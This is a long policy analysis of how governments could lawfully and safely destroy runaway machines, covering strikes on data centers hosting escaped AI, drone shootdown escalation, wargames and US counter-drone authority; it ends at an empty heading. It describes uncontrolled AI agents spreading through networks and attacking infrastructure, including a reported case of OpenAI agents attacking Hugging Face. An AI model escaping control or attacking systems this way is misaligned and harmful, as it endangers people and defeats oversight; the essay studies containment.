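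Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies these tests to the strikes in the Gulf. A data center that processes intelligence or runs military AI would pass the first test. The building itself has to serve the military or be certain to do so, so a contract between its owner and an army is not enough. Training a military model there before anyone deployed it does not count either. The Intercept (2026) warns that server farms may now have the same status as bomb factories.

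These tests fit a runaway AI badly. If an enemy's army is using the program to direct its drones, the building where the program runs is probably a military objective, whether or not the army fully controls the program. But if the program belongs to a company and has escaped, no armed force is using the building. A government could argue that the program's attacks on power stations are military action, but that stretches the term, because the law assumes that people are fighting on each side, and a program that no army is using is not a party to a war.

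Attackers are often in doubt about whether an object is civilian, and lawyers disagree about what the law then requires. The usual view is that they must presume it is. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the Pentagon's original Law of War Manual of 2015 denied that customary law contained any such presumption. The revised manual tells commanders to presume that objects are protected unless their information indicates otherwise. However, Lawfare notes that an Army legal deskbook rejects the presumption for objects as a matter of law.

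The Just Security article treats doubt about a target as a matter of degree. How much doubt is tolerable depends on what the attack would achieve, how likely it is to succeed and how much civilians would suffer if the attacker were wrong. These are close to the quantities in the earlier comparison of striking and holding, but the law also requires the attacker to decide that the target is military before attacking. Iranian state television claimed that the strikes on data centers were meant to identify the centers' role in supporting the enemy. Bombing a building to find out whether it is a lawful target is unlawful, so a government could not lawfully bomb one to find out whether a rogue AI was inside.

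Experts disagree about whether the Gulf strikes were lawful because so little information is public. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told Euronews (2026) that the site was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. According to Just Security, outsiders cannot judge definitively whether the attacks were lawful, but they were unlawful if no military was using the buildings or almost certain to use them.

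### Counting the harm to civilians

A building that qualifies as a military objective still contains people and serves other customers. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that the more civilians depend on a shared facility, the more seriously an attacker must consider alternatives.

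Governments disagree about whether damage to the civilian part of a shared building counts as civilian damage. Suppose a data center has 100 servers, three running a military AI and 97 serving hospitals and banks. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible object as entirely a military objective, so they would not count the loss of the 97 civilian servers as civilian damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count it. Both sides would count harm to the technicians and the foreseeable death of a patient whose hospital lost its records, but not people's loss of access to their bank accounts.

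Those wider effects are hard to predict. A 2021 fire at an OVHcloud data center in Strasbourg took down more than 3.6 million web pages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). An attacker seldom knows which customers use a building, and is responsible only for foreseeable effects. A weakness of this rule is that it gives attackers a reason not to investigate too closely.

The existence of copies also affects whether a strike is lawful. According to a Just Security article, destroying one of several sites that hold the same data usually offers a definite but limited advantage. The law allows less civilian harm when the advantage is smaller, so a strike that would leave the same program running elsewhere might be unlawful even if the building was a military objective. A strike might also be unlawful if the building's operator would have cut the program off when asked, because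 attackers must use a less harmful method when it is feasible and gives the same result.

Defenders must also do what is feasible to keep civilians away from military objectives, and a Just Security article suggests housing military systems apart from health or banking data. Developers of dangerous AI have no such duty under the law of war, but the same separation would help them. If the only running copy were in a building that no hospital relied on, officials could shut it down with far less hesitation.

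### The limits in peacetime

Most containment crises would start in peacetime, when governments cannot rely on the law of war and must follow human rights law, which is stricter. The European Convention on Human Rights allows potentially lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary for a purpose such as protecting someone from unlawful violence. Unlike the law of war, it does not let officials weigh bystander deaths against military advantage.

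Germany's parliament passed the statute at issue in the 2006 ruling in response to a peacetime scare. In January 2003, a man in a stolen motor glider circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank's tower. He landed safely. The statute allowed a shootdown only if nothing else would avert the danger.

The Federal Constitutional Court objected to killing innocent passengers, but its objection did not cover aircraft that were empty or carried only attackers. Attackers had chosen to create the danger and could end it by turning away, so the state would be holding them responsible for their own conduct by shooting them down.

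The court also distrusted the information officials would have. Pilots had told it that people on the ground could rarely be certain what was happening in a cockpit, and that officials would have to decide within minutes. This uncertainty weighs less against shooting down an empty drone, because a mistake kills no passengers. In 2012, the full court relaxed its other objection and accepted that the armed forces could use military weapons at home in exceptional emergencies of catastrophic proportions, but the protection for innocent people aboard remained.

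Residents under a falling drone differ somewhat from the passengers, because the shot would put them at risk rather than certainly kill them, and the drone might have killed them anyway. Technicians in a data center are much more like the passengers. Warning them and evacuating the building first would remove most of the objection to a strike and make the case legally more like that of the pilotless aircraft, but a warning takes time.

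The European Court of Human Rights has been somewhat more permissive than the German court. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theater where armed militants held more than 800 hostages, and over 120 hostages died. In 2011, the European court accepted that using the gas had been justified, because the militants could have killed everyone. But it held that Russia had violated the right to life, mainly because the authorities had planned the rescue and medical care badly. A government that shot down a drone over houses without sending ambulances could face the same criticism.

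### Firing into another state

The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against one another. A government that wanted to destroy a machine in another country without that country's consent would need an exception, and the three it might claim all have serious problems.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". A government could argue that an AI's attack on its power grid is an armed attack because of the damage it does. Buchan notes that a growing number of states treat cyber operations as force when their effects are comparable to those of conventional weapons. Many governments also accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen, if waiting would make it too late to respond.

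But the International Court of Justice counts only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, so a hack that disabled some servers would not qualify. An accident may not qualify even if the damage is severe. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the court gave weight to the lack of evidence that a mine had been laid with the specific intention of harming American ships. A malfunctioning program has no such intention, and the state where it is running may not know about it. Buchan says scholars have barely examined the role of intention in the ban on force, because with ordinary weapons the intention is usually obvious.

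Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, the victim of an armed attack by a non-state attacker may act on a third state's territory if that state is unwilling or unable to address the threat. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) describes the doctrine as a controversial reading of self-defense. The United States relied on it when it bombed the Islamic State group in Syria in 2014. The doctrine would appeal to states in a containment crisis, because a host government might be protecting a company or lack the skill to stop its program.

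Many states reject the "unwilling or unable" doctrine because the UN Charter doesn't mention it and because powerful states would decide for themselves which states were unwilling. It is also unclear whether a rogue program can be an attacker at all. And a host state may fail to act because it doesn't know about the attack. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were responsible. If the victim had been a foreign ministry, the American government could not have stopped the agents any sooner, but calling that government unable would hardly have been fair. The victim would at least have to share its evidence and ask for help, unless there was no time.

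A state can plead necessity without identifying an attacker. Under rules drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, a state may be excused for breaking an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it affects, and a state that contributed to the peril cannot plead necessity.

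The commission's best example is Britain's bombing of the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, which was, in a sense, an attack on a machine. In March 1967, the Liberian-registered ship ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and began to leak oil toward the coast. After salvage attempts failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Nobody was aboard, and no state protested. A runaway ship drifting toward a harbor would be a close parallel.

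A data center in a foreign city would be a harder case than the wreck, which lay outside any state's territory and whose owner had little left to lose. The commission's rules also say that necessity cannot excuse a breach of the most fundamental norms of international law, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression among them. The plea of necessity is therefore much stronger for measures short of force, such as briefly interfering with a foreign server. The country whose company built the AI might be unable to plead necessity even for those measures, because it helped to cause the peril.

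### Three cases

If a government loses control of its own drone over one of its own cities, it does not need to show hostile intent before destroying it, because the drone is its own property. The legal limits on firing come from the danger to people below. If the drone is unarmed, firing will rarely be absolutely necessary while the authorities can still follow it, try to restore the link and clear the likely crash site. If it is armed and heading for a crowd, firing may well meet that standard, but the pilot should fire over the least populated ground still ahead. The German court's concern for innocent people on the ground would still apply, though its objection to killing passengers would not.

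When a foreign drone of unknown purpose enters a country's airspace, officials may act against it without first proving an armed attack, because the country controls that airspace and foreign military drones may not enter it without permission. They should still try to identify it, because the convention that governs civil aviation bars the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. States adopted that amendment in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and it took effect in 1998. It might cover a private drone, and it would certainly cover an airliner mistaken for a drone. A pilot has time to look at an aircraft that is slow, unarmed and over open country, but a dive at a fuel depot is enough to justify firing.

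Over or in international waters, a state can't argue that the machine is an intruder, and the owner's rights are stronger. In December 2016, a Chinese warship seized an underwater drone belonging to the American survey ship *Bowditch* in the South China Sea. Schmitt and Goddard recount that the United States demanded it back as a "sovereign immune vessel", and China returned it about five days later. China could not have returned the drone if it had destroyed it.

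If an AI running in a neutral country's data center is attacking hospitals abroad, the victim state first has to ask the host state to act and share enough evidence for the host to find the program. If the host agrees, its police and the data center's operator can stop the program, and no question of force between states arises. If the host refuses, the victim state can still disconnect its own networks and ask other countries to do the same.

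For a strike to be lawful, the program's attack would have to be grave enough to count as an armed attack, and still be going on or about to resume. The victim state would need good evidence that the program was in the targeted building and that destroying it would help, because a strike that left copies running could hardly be necessary. It would also have to show that no lesser measure would work and that the expected deaths were not excessive. Even then, states that reject the "unwilling or unable" doctrine would call the strike illegal, and the host state would be entitled to treat it as an attack. If the host were neutral in a war already under way, the victim would also have to justify bringing the fighting onto neutral territory.

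## Whether force against machines escalates a conflict

A government with the right to treat a strike as an attack can still choose not to retaliate, depending partly on what it has lost. One hypothesis is that leaders mind losing a machine much less than losing a crew, so a shootdown that kills nobody should rarely lead to escalation. A rival hypothesis is that both sides are less careful when only machines are at risk. Governments send drones where they would not send pilots, their opponents shoot at drones more readily, and every incident is another chance for escalation.

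The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argues in *Game of Drones* that drones make clashes between states more frequent but less intense. Whether the overall danger rises depends on the size of each effect. Suppose two rivals shoot down two crewed aircraft a year, and each incident has a 5 percent chance of leading to serious fighting. The yearly risk is about 10 percent. If drones raise the number of shootdowns to six but cut the chance to 1 percent each, the yearly risk falls to about 6 percent. If they cut the chance only to 2 percent, the yearly risk rises to about 11 percent.

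Some evidence suggests that drones lower the threshold for using force. UNIDIR (2023) warns that armed drones can lead leaders to believe that force carries little risk. In a survey by the Center for a New American Security, almost 70 percent of respondents were willing to deploy drones in contested territory, according to AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) uses a mathematical model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. It concludes that autonomous weapons may make war more likely, partly by making it cheaper, though none of the effects is guaranteed.

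### When the aircraft has no crew

The best experiment on retaliation dates from 2017, according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019). Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams (*Wargame of Drones*, 2022). Each team acted as an American military planning cell and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander. In the scenario, the invented state of Katunia had a territorial dispute with an American ally and had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

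All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, while none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests and shows of force, and one wanted fighters to escort future drones. Their players made jokes, including "Send them a bill for the MQ-1." An Army colonel on one of the teams that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Two of those three teams would have sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, despite knowing the risk.

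If three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is one in 35, or about 3 percent. This suggests that losing a crew made a difference, but seven teams is a very small sample. The players were all Americans advising a commander, and civilian leaders might have paid more attention to public opinion. Nobody played Katunia, so the teams never had to deal with its reaction. The MC-12 also costs about four times as much as a Predator, though the teams that lost one talked about the crew and didn't mention the money.

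Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the pilot survived, so they seem to treat the two kinds of aircraft differently even when no one dies.

The experiment also gives the cheap-losses hypothesis some support. Three of the four drone teams worried that a weak response would damage America's reputation, and one threatened force if Katunia attacked again. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated shootdowns could provoke a harsher response. In another wargame he reports, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. In a later book, quoted by Space Daily, he writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning that they give states more ways to confront each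 other without killing anyone.

In a containment crisis, the owner of a runaway drone has even less reason for anger than the players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames had, especially if the owner has asked for help. But the players stayed calm partly because they thought of the Predator as old and disposable. One officer said that special forces or a strike might be an option if they had lost an extremely sensitive aircraft. An advanced AI model would be much more valuable than a Predator, and a staffed data center has people inside, so striking it would be closer to shooting down the crewed MC-12 than to shooting down the drone.

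### When machines also make the decisions

Lin-Greenberg's drone had a remote pilot. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which machines also made some of the decisions. In the scenario, China was the dominant regional power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. All four had AI and autonomous weapons.

In a war game described in an article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, China's AI recommended blockading a single Japanese port with a single destroyer. The American side couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down autonomous aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese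 submarine, causing the first human deaths of the game. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew with casualties. The American players said they would next have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

Yuna Wong, who led the study, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. Instead, people died in the wargame, and "It was a different game after that." This fits the view that leaders respond most strongly to human deaths. But the attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft came first, and China may have thought it was safe to attack them because nobody was aboard. Each of those losses was tolerable when it happened, but together they led to the human deaths that changed the game.

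According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the RAND team concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. In the team's wargame, China was closer to the more dangerous arrangement. Japan and the United States were closer to the safer one, which left them reacting to China's moves. RAND also warns that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict.

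This evidence is weaker than Lin-Greenberg's because the RAND team played only one game, with no version with crewed forces for comparison. Newer work has not settled the matter. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomized crisis simulations from early 2023 in which a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategy. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* covers games in which AI models chose the moves, and suggests that some models may escalate because of the goals a game sets rather than their own tendencies. It acknowledges that its three cases, with only a few runs each, cannot show which explanation is right.

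### What governments have done

Two shootdowns on Turkey's border in 2015 come closest to a natural experiment, because they involved the same two governments only a month apart. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. In November, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, as Lin-Greenberg recounts.

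The shootdown of the American Global Hawk in June 2019 came much closer to causing a war. President Trump said he had approved strikes on Iranian sites and called them off about ten minutes beforehand, after hearing that they might kill 150 people. He thought those deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. The drone had cost about $130 million, but Trump emphasized that "We had nobody in the drone." The World (2022) likewise concludes that the incident did not start a broader war because the drone had no crew.

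Trump's later decisions support that reading. In December 2019, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia and bombed it two days later. On January 3, 2020, after protesters had attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Six months earlier, Trump had refused to kill Iranians over the loss of an expensive machine. Other things had changed in that time, so the contractor's death cannot fully explain the different response.

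On March 14, 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea. According to the US military, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and one struck its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched. The United States protested, released video of the encounter and continued its drone flights. The two countries' defense ministers spoke by telephone the day after the incident. Russia's defense ministry nominated the pilots for awards.

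The restraint that followed the Reaper incident may have had causes other than the drone's lack of a crew. In September 2022, a Russian fighter released a missile near a crewed British surveillance plane. Nobody was hurt, and Britain also showed restraint, publicly accepting Russia's explanation that there had been a technical malfunction.

In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down up to four of them, the first time during the war that NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over allied territory. Poland called for consultations with its allies, and NATO sent more forces to its eastern flank. Russia said it had not meant to attack targets in Poland, and it did not retaliate for the shootdowns. The defense may have caused some of the worst damage. Polish media reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had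 hit a house in the village of Wyryki.

Nine days later, three crewed Russian MiG-31 fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, and NATO jets escorted them out without firing. The contrast fits both hypotheses, since NATO pilots fired on the drones but not on the crewed jets, and Russia tolerated the loss of the drones. The comparison is imperfect because escorts cannot signal to a drone as they can to a pilot, and the drones might have been heading for targets in Poland.

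These incidents ended without a war, but so do most incidents. CNAS (2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. In 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 and killed its pilot at the height of the missile crisis, and the United States didn't retaliate. These few peaceful outcomes are therefore only modest evidence that machines make crises safer. The difference in how leaders responded is more informative, and it mostly supports the view that losing a machine provokes them less.

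### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In most of those cases, both governments soon knew whose machine it was and who had attacked it. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had to decide without this information. Smith and colleagues ran the same scenario four times over two months, beginning in the spring of 2025. About 50 people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. Each session lasted two hours, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

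When the first turn began, the cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and similar attacks were under way around the world. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. They did not communicate with anyone, and their motives were unknown.

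The players wanted very different responses for each suspect.

| Suspect | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Adversary |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

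The players recognized that these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help in shutting down networks. To choose between them, officials would need to consider how much harm each mistake would do, as well as who is most likely to blame. If wrongly mobilizing against China would do four times as much harm as wrongly holding back, for example, mobilizing makes sense only if officials are more than 80 percent sure that China is to blame. At 60 percent, China would be the leading suspect, but mobilizing would still be a mistake.

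In every run, once the players knew that an AI was responsible, they wanted to attack it but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also saw value in capturing and analyzing versions of the model. These aims can conflict, since a pulse may destroy what analysts need. But this AI had spread so widely that officials could in principle capture one copy and attack the rest. The players didn't think the government could yet do either quickly enough.

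Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians should help, perhaps by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes might destroy systems the country needed to end the crisis, and could make the damage worse. Neither group agreed on an answer. The objection seems stronger, because a frightened crowd would struggle to tell an infected delivery robot from an uninfected one, or from a machine bringing medicine to a hospital.

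Because the players were unsure about other countries, they also asked for rules of engagement for novel threats, ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis, and a back channel to China. The two governments would set up the back channel in advance so that officials already knew each other. A message meant to deter China could make it less willing to cooperate, so the back channel would have to carry both threats and requests for help.

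The exercise shows how experienced people reason when they don't know who attacked them, but it can't show how often a real government would choose the wrong suspect. Real intelligence agencies might never reach the certainty stated in the second turn's briefing. The players asked for better ways to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, and to tell whether an attack was accidental. The Hugging Face case supports their request, because OpenAI was slow to recognize its own agents.

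### How a strike looks from the other side

Suppose an AI program has escaped and is running in a data center in another country, and a government bombs the building to stop it. The attacking government may think of this as destroying a machine, but the host government sees foreign weapons hit its territory and kill its citizens. The host government may never have heard of the program, and even if it has, it cannot tell in the first minutes whether the strike is a single act or the start of a campaign.

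The strike could look worse if the host's armed forces also rely on the data center. They may lose communications just as the missiles arrive, as many officers would expect at the start of a war. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), the nuclear policy scholar James Acton similarly warned that conventional attacks on command systems that also serve nuclear forces could look like preparation for a nuclear attack.

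The host country would also have reasons to doubt the attacker's explanation for the strike. The attacker gains an advantage by destroying a competitor's AI hardware, and it may be unwilling to publish its evidence if that would reveal how it spies. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologized and said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, but China's government rejected that explanation. China suspended military contacts, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings, but China did not respond with force.

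Even a cyberattack that shut the program down without harming anyone could alarm the host, because it would show that a foreign government was already inside an important network. It would probably be less provocative than a missile, though. The host could keep the cyberattack quiet, as governments sometimes do after losing a drone, but deaths in a city would be almost impossible to hide.

Asking the host to stop the program avoids these dangers. If there is no time for that, a warning makes a strike less likely to start a war, though it could let the owner move the program or defend the site.

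### Whether mutual sabotage would be stable

The host country would be even more suspicious if governments had already threatened to sabotage one another's AI projects. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on that threat. If the United States bombed a Chinese data center to stop a runaway program, the attack would look just like the physical strikes that governments threaten under MAIM. An ordinary accident could also look like sabotage.

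Critics say that MAIM would be less stable than nuclear deterrence because states would have to act earlier and on worse evidence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to attack first if it judges that a rival is close to a decisive lead. Wildeford objects that MAIM has no clear red line. Without one, a government may misjudge a rival's progress and bomb a project that threatened nobody.

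In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so the fear that a rival will soon be able to disarm them could provoke an attack even if the fear is baseless. Miles Brundage agrees that a state with this fear may feel compelled to strike first. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before advanced AI arrives, when nobody knows how far anyone else has got. If she is right, repeated sabotage under MAIM would prolong that period.

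States that expect sabotage also have good reason to hide and protect their projects. Mueller lists hardening and concealment among the ways to discourage attacks. But MAIM requires rivals to watch one another closely, so successful concealment would leave them less sure and more inclined to assume the worst. When sabotage is covert, a state can't credibly threaten to punish it, because the state may never learn who carried it out.

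MAIM's proponents have replies to much of this. Hendrycks and Khoja predict that frightened governments would sabotage threatening projects anyway. If they are right, the realistic alternative to MAIM may be the same attacks with less warning. For the missing red line, proponents suggest watching for intelligence recursion, the point at which AI systems carry out AI research themselves, with little or no human involvement, and improve very rapidly. Governments could tell one another in advance that they would treat this as a threat and how they would respond.

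*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends measures to limit escalation. States would spell out the steps between covert sabotage and open attack, build large data centers far from cities, and allow inspections to reassure their rivals. Remote data centers would also help in a containment crisis, since fewer people would live near a building that officials might have to shut down or bomb.

The reply that sabotage would happen anyway is a fair answer to critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful world. It shows that the alternatives may also be unstable, not that MAIM is stable. The proposed red line is better than none, but companies are likely to automate research gradually, so there may be no particular day on which a rival crosses it. James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. If leaders believed him, they would have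 much less reason to bomb a rival's data centers, though in a crisis they might not want to rely on his argument.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Many of these dangers come from misunderstanding, so governments need a way to explain themselves quickly. On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a separate continuing dialogue on advanced AI. Axios reported that the American side calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November.

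According to CBS News, the two presidents had agreed to set up the channel, and by early October there was no public sign that anyone had used it. "AI incidents" could cover an escaped program like the one in the RAND exercise, but it's unclear from the term alone whether a runaway drone counts, or whether a government has to call before striking a machine on the other's territory. Both sides would have to agree on what counts as an incident, how soon to report it and who will be available to answer at any hour.

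Governments don't always use their direct lines to each other. After the United States shot down the Chinese balloon in 2023, China refused a call from the American defense secretary to his counterpart. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan, another nuclear power. The two countries had a military hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it promptly, and India publicly admitted the accident only two days later. The missile was a machine out of its owner's control, but it had no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan waited and did not retaliate, which is largely why the crisis stayed calm.

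The United States can also reduce the danger without China's cooperation. Experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that America and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed ships even if China rejected them or broke its word (Breaking Defense, 2024). By the same reasoning, an American promise to report any runaway system heading toward another country, including its last known position and whether it is armed, would help the people in its path even if China never made the same promise.

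## Who holds the authority to decide

In the United States, who may order the destruction of a runaway machine depends on what the machine is and where it is.

| Target | Who can act now | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone near a protected military site | The base commander | Only at sites the Pentagon has designated |
| Small drone elsewhere in the country | Homeland Security, the Justice Department, and some state and local police | Local police need training first |
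| Large aircraft in American airspace | The president, the defense secretary and the generals they authorize | The danger to people aboard and below |
| AI program on a company's servers | The developer, cloud provider or data center operator | Officials have no quick way to compel them |
| Data center abroad | The president | International law and the risk of war |

### Drones over the United States

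Section 130i of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, lets the defense secretary authorize soldiers, civilian staff and trained contractors to destroy drones near American bases. Congress last amended the section in December 2025, and the power expires at the end of 2030. The 2021 version did not mention contractors, and it set aside the whole federal criminal code for anyone using the power. The present version sets aside only particular laws, such as those on destroying aircraft and intercepting communications.

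The power applies only at "covered" sites, which serve missions such as nuclear deterrence or missile defense. In early 2025, General Gregory Guillot, the head of Northern Command, said that roughly half of American installations qualified, according to Air University. The list of qualifying categories has since grown from nine to eleven. One category could cover any base closed to the public that the Pentagon certifies as critical to national defense, so many more may qualify today. At a base that isn't covered, a commander who shoots down a drone could face prosecution, Military Times reports.

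Guidance from December 2025 moved these decisions further down the chain of command. The heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force departments can now decide which sites to cover, and can delegate that decision to their service chiefs, according to *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The department's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* explains that the Pentagon deliberately avoided detailed criteria for when to fire, to leave commanders flexible. That flexibility helps when a system malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw. But two commanders may treat the same drone differently, and without detailed criteria it is harder to show afterward that one of them was wrong.

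The Pentagon must coordinate with the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aviation, before doing anything under section 130i that might affect aviation safety. If the transportation secretary objects, the defense secretary must consult on reducing the danger but does not need permission to continue.

Northern Command, which is responsible for defending the American homeland, mostly plays a supporting role against drones. In 2024, Guillot told a military symposium that his command had no formal role against small drones, Breaking Defense (2024) reported. That November, Pentagon leaders made it the "synchronizer, integrator, and/or coordinator" of the effort, according to The Watch's *USNORTHCOM commander advocates for expanded authorities and investment in UAS countermeasures*. Base commanders remain responsible for their own defense, and Northern Command can send help when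 they need it, The War Zone's *Drones Over U.S. Bases May Be Threatening Spy Flights* explains. It has bought portable counter-drone equipment for this purpose, which a team tested in North Dakota in October 2025, DefenseScoop (2026) reports. But clearer authority would not fix equipment shortages. In August 2026, the command's deputy leader said the military was "ill-equipped" to stop a swarm at home because it lacked sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop.

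Homeland Security and the Justice Department protect other critical infrastructure, and the energy secretary has separate authority over drones at certain nuclear sites. A runaway drone that left a base, passed a power station and reached a town could therefore fall under the authority of three agencies within minutes.

### An exercise and two mistakes

In March 2025, the Army's office for countering small drones worked with RAND to test these arrangements in a tabletop exercise. RAND's *Defending U.S. Military Bases Against Drones* (2025) describes how more than 100 participants from more than two dozen federal agencies discussed hypothetical drone flights toward Fort Bliss in Texas and Joint Base Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, at various heights, distances and bearings.

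The players often disagreed about who was responsible for what. RAND researcher Christopher Pernin, who helped run the exercise, told Military Times that participants would name the person they thought was responsible, and that person would be in the room and deny it. He also imagined a drone flying down the Potomac toward the Pentagon. The defenders would have 67 seconds to find out whether the FAA had approved the flight.

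The exercise identified three conditions for bringing in Northern Command: drones overwhelm a base's own defenses, appear at several bases at once, or undermine public trust in the military and government. A commander can recognize the first two fairly easily, but nobody can measure public trust during an incursion. The designers also saw a role for National Guard teams that can deploy within 90 minutes. They could help with drones that return night after night but would arrive far too late for the drone on the Potomac.

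Much of the exercise is secret, and discussing an attack is easier than responding to one. But less than a year later, the confusion the exercise had revealed appeared at one of the same bases.

At Fort Bliss on February 9, 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection officers fired a military laser at what they took for a drug cartel's drone. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had approved lending them the weapon, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*. An American official told NPR, in a report carried by WRVO (2026), that the target was apparently a metallic party balloon. The next night, the FAA announced that it was closing the airspace over El Paso for ten days, but it reopened the airspace in under eight hours. Airlines canceled 14 flights, and several air ambulances diverted.

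Accounts differ. The administration at first blamed the closure on an incursion by cartel drones. Funk and Toropin (2026) wrote in *Our heads are exploding* that the laser hit nothing, but DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reported that it brought down an object later identified as balloons. The sources agree that CBP used the laser without coordinating with the FAA. DW reported that the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the weapon's safety on February 20. The officers fired 11 days before that meeting, which might have prevented the closure.

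On February 26, soldiers near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso, used a laser to shoot down a drone that seemed threatening. The drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection, which had launched it without telling the military task force on the border. The same day, a Pentagon nominee told senators that the law required coordination with the FAA but not its approval. He was probably right about the law, but coordination would still have been wise.

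Both mistakes happened because the people with the laser fired before they knew what the target was, not because officials were slow or lacked a weapon. The second is more worrying for a containment crisis, because one part of the government destroyed a drone that another part still controlled. Standing orders to shoot down runaway drones at once would make such errors more likely unless every agency can see what the others are flying.

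The two agencies responded with joint tests in New Mexico on March 7 and 8. DefenseScoop reports that the laser's safety system kept it from firing when the system detected signals from aircraft. At one point the laser shut off because an unrelated airplane was approaching an airport in Albuquerque, miles away. On April 10, the agencies announced a safety agreement, which they have not published. Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026) says the agreement allows pre-approved use under defined conditions, but the FAA's announcement (2026) mentions only a safety assessment and continued coordination. The automatic safeguard should protect airliners, but it would not have prevented the first mistake, because a party balloon sends no signal.

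### Germany and Lithuania

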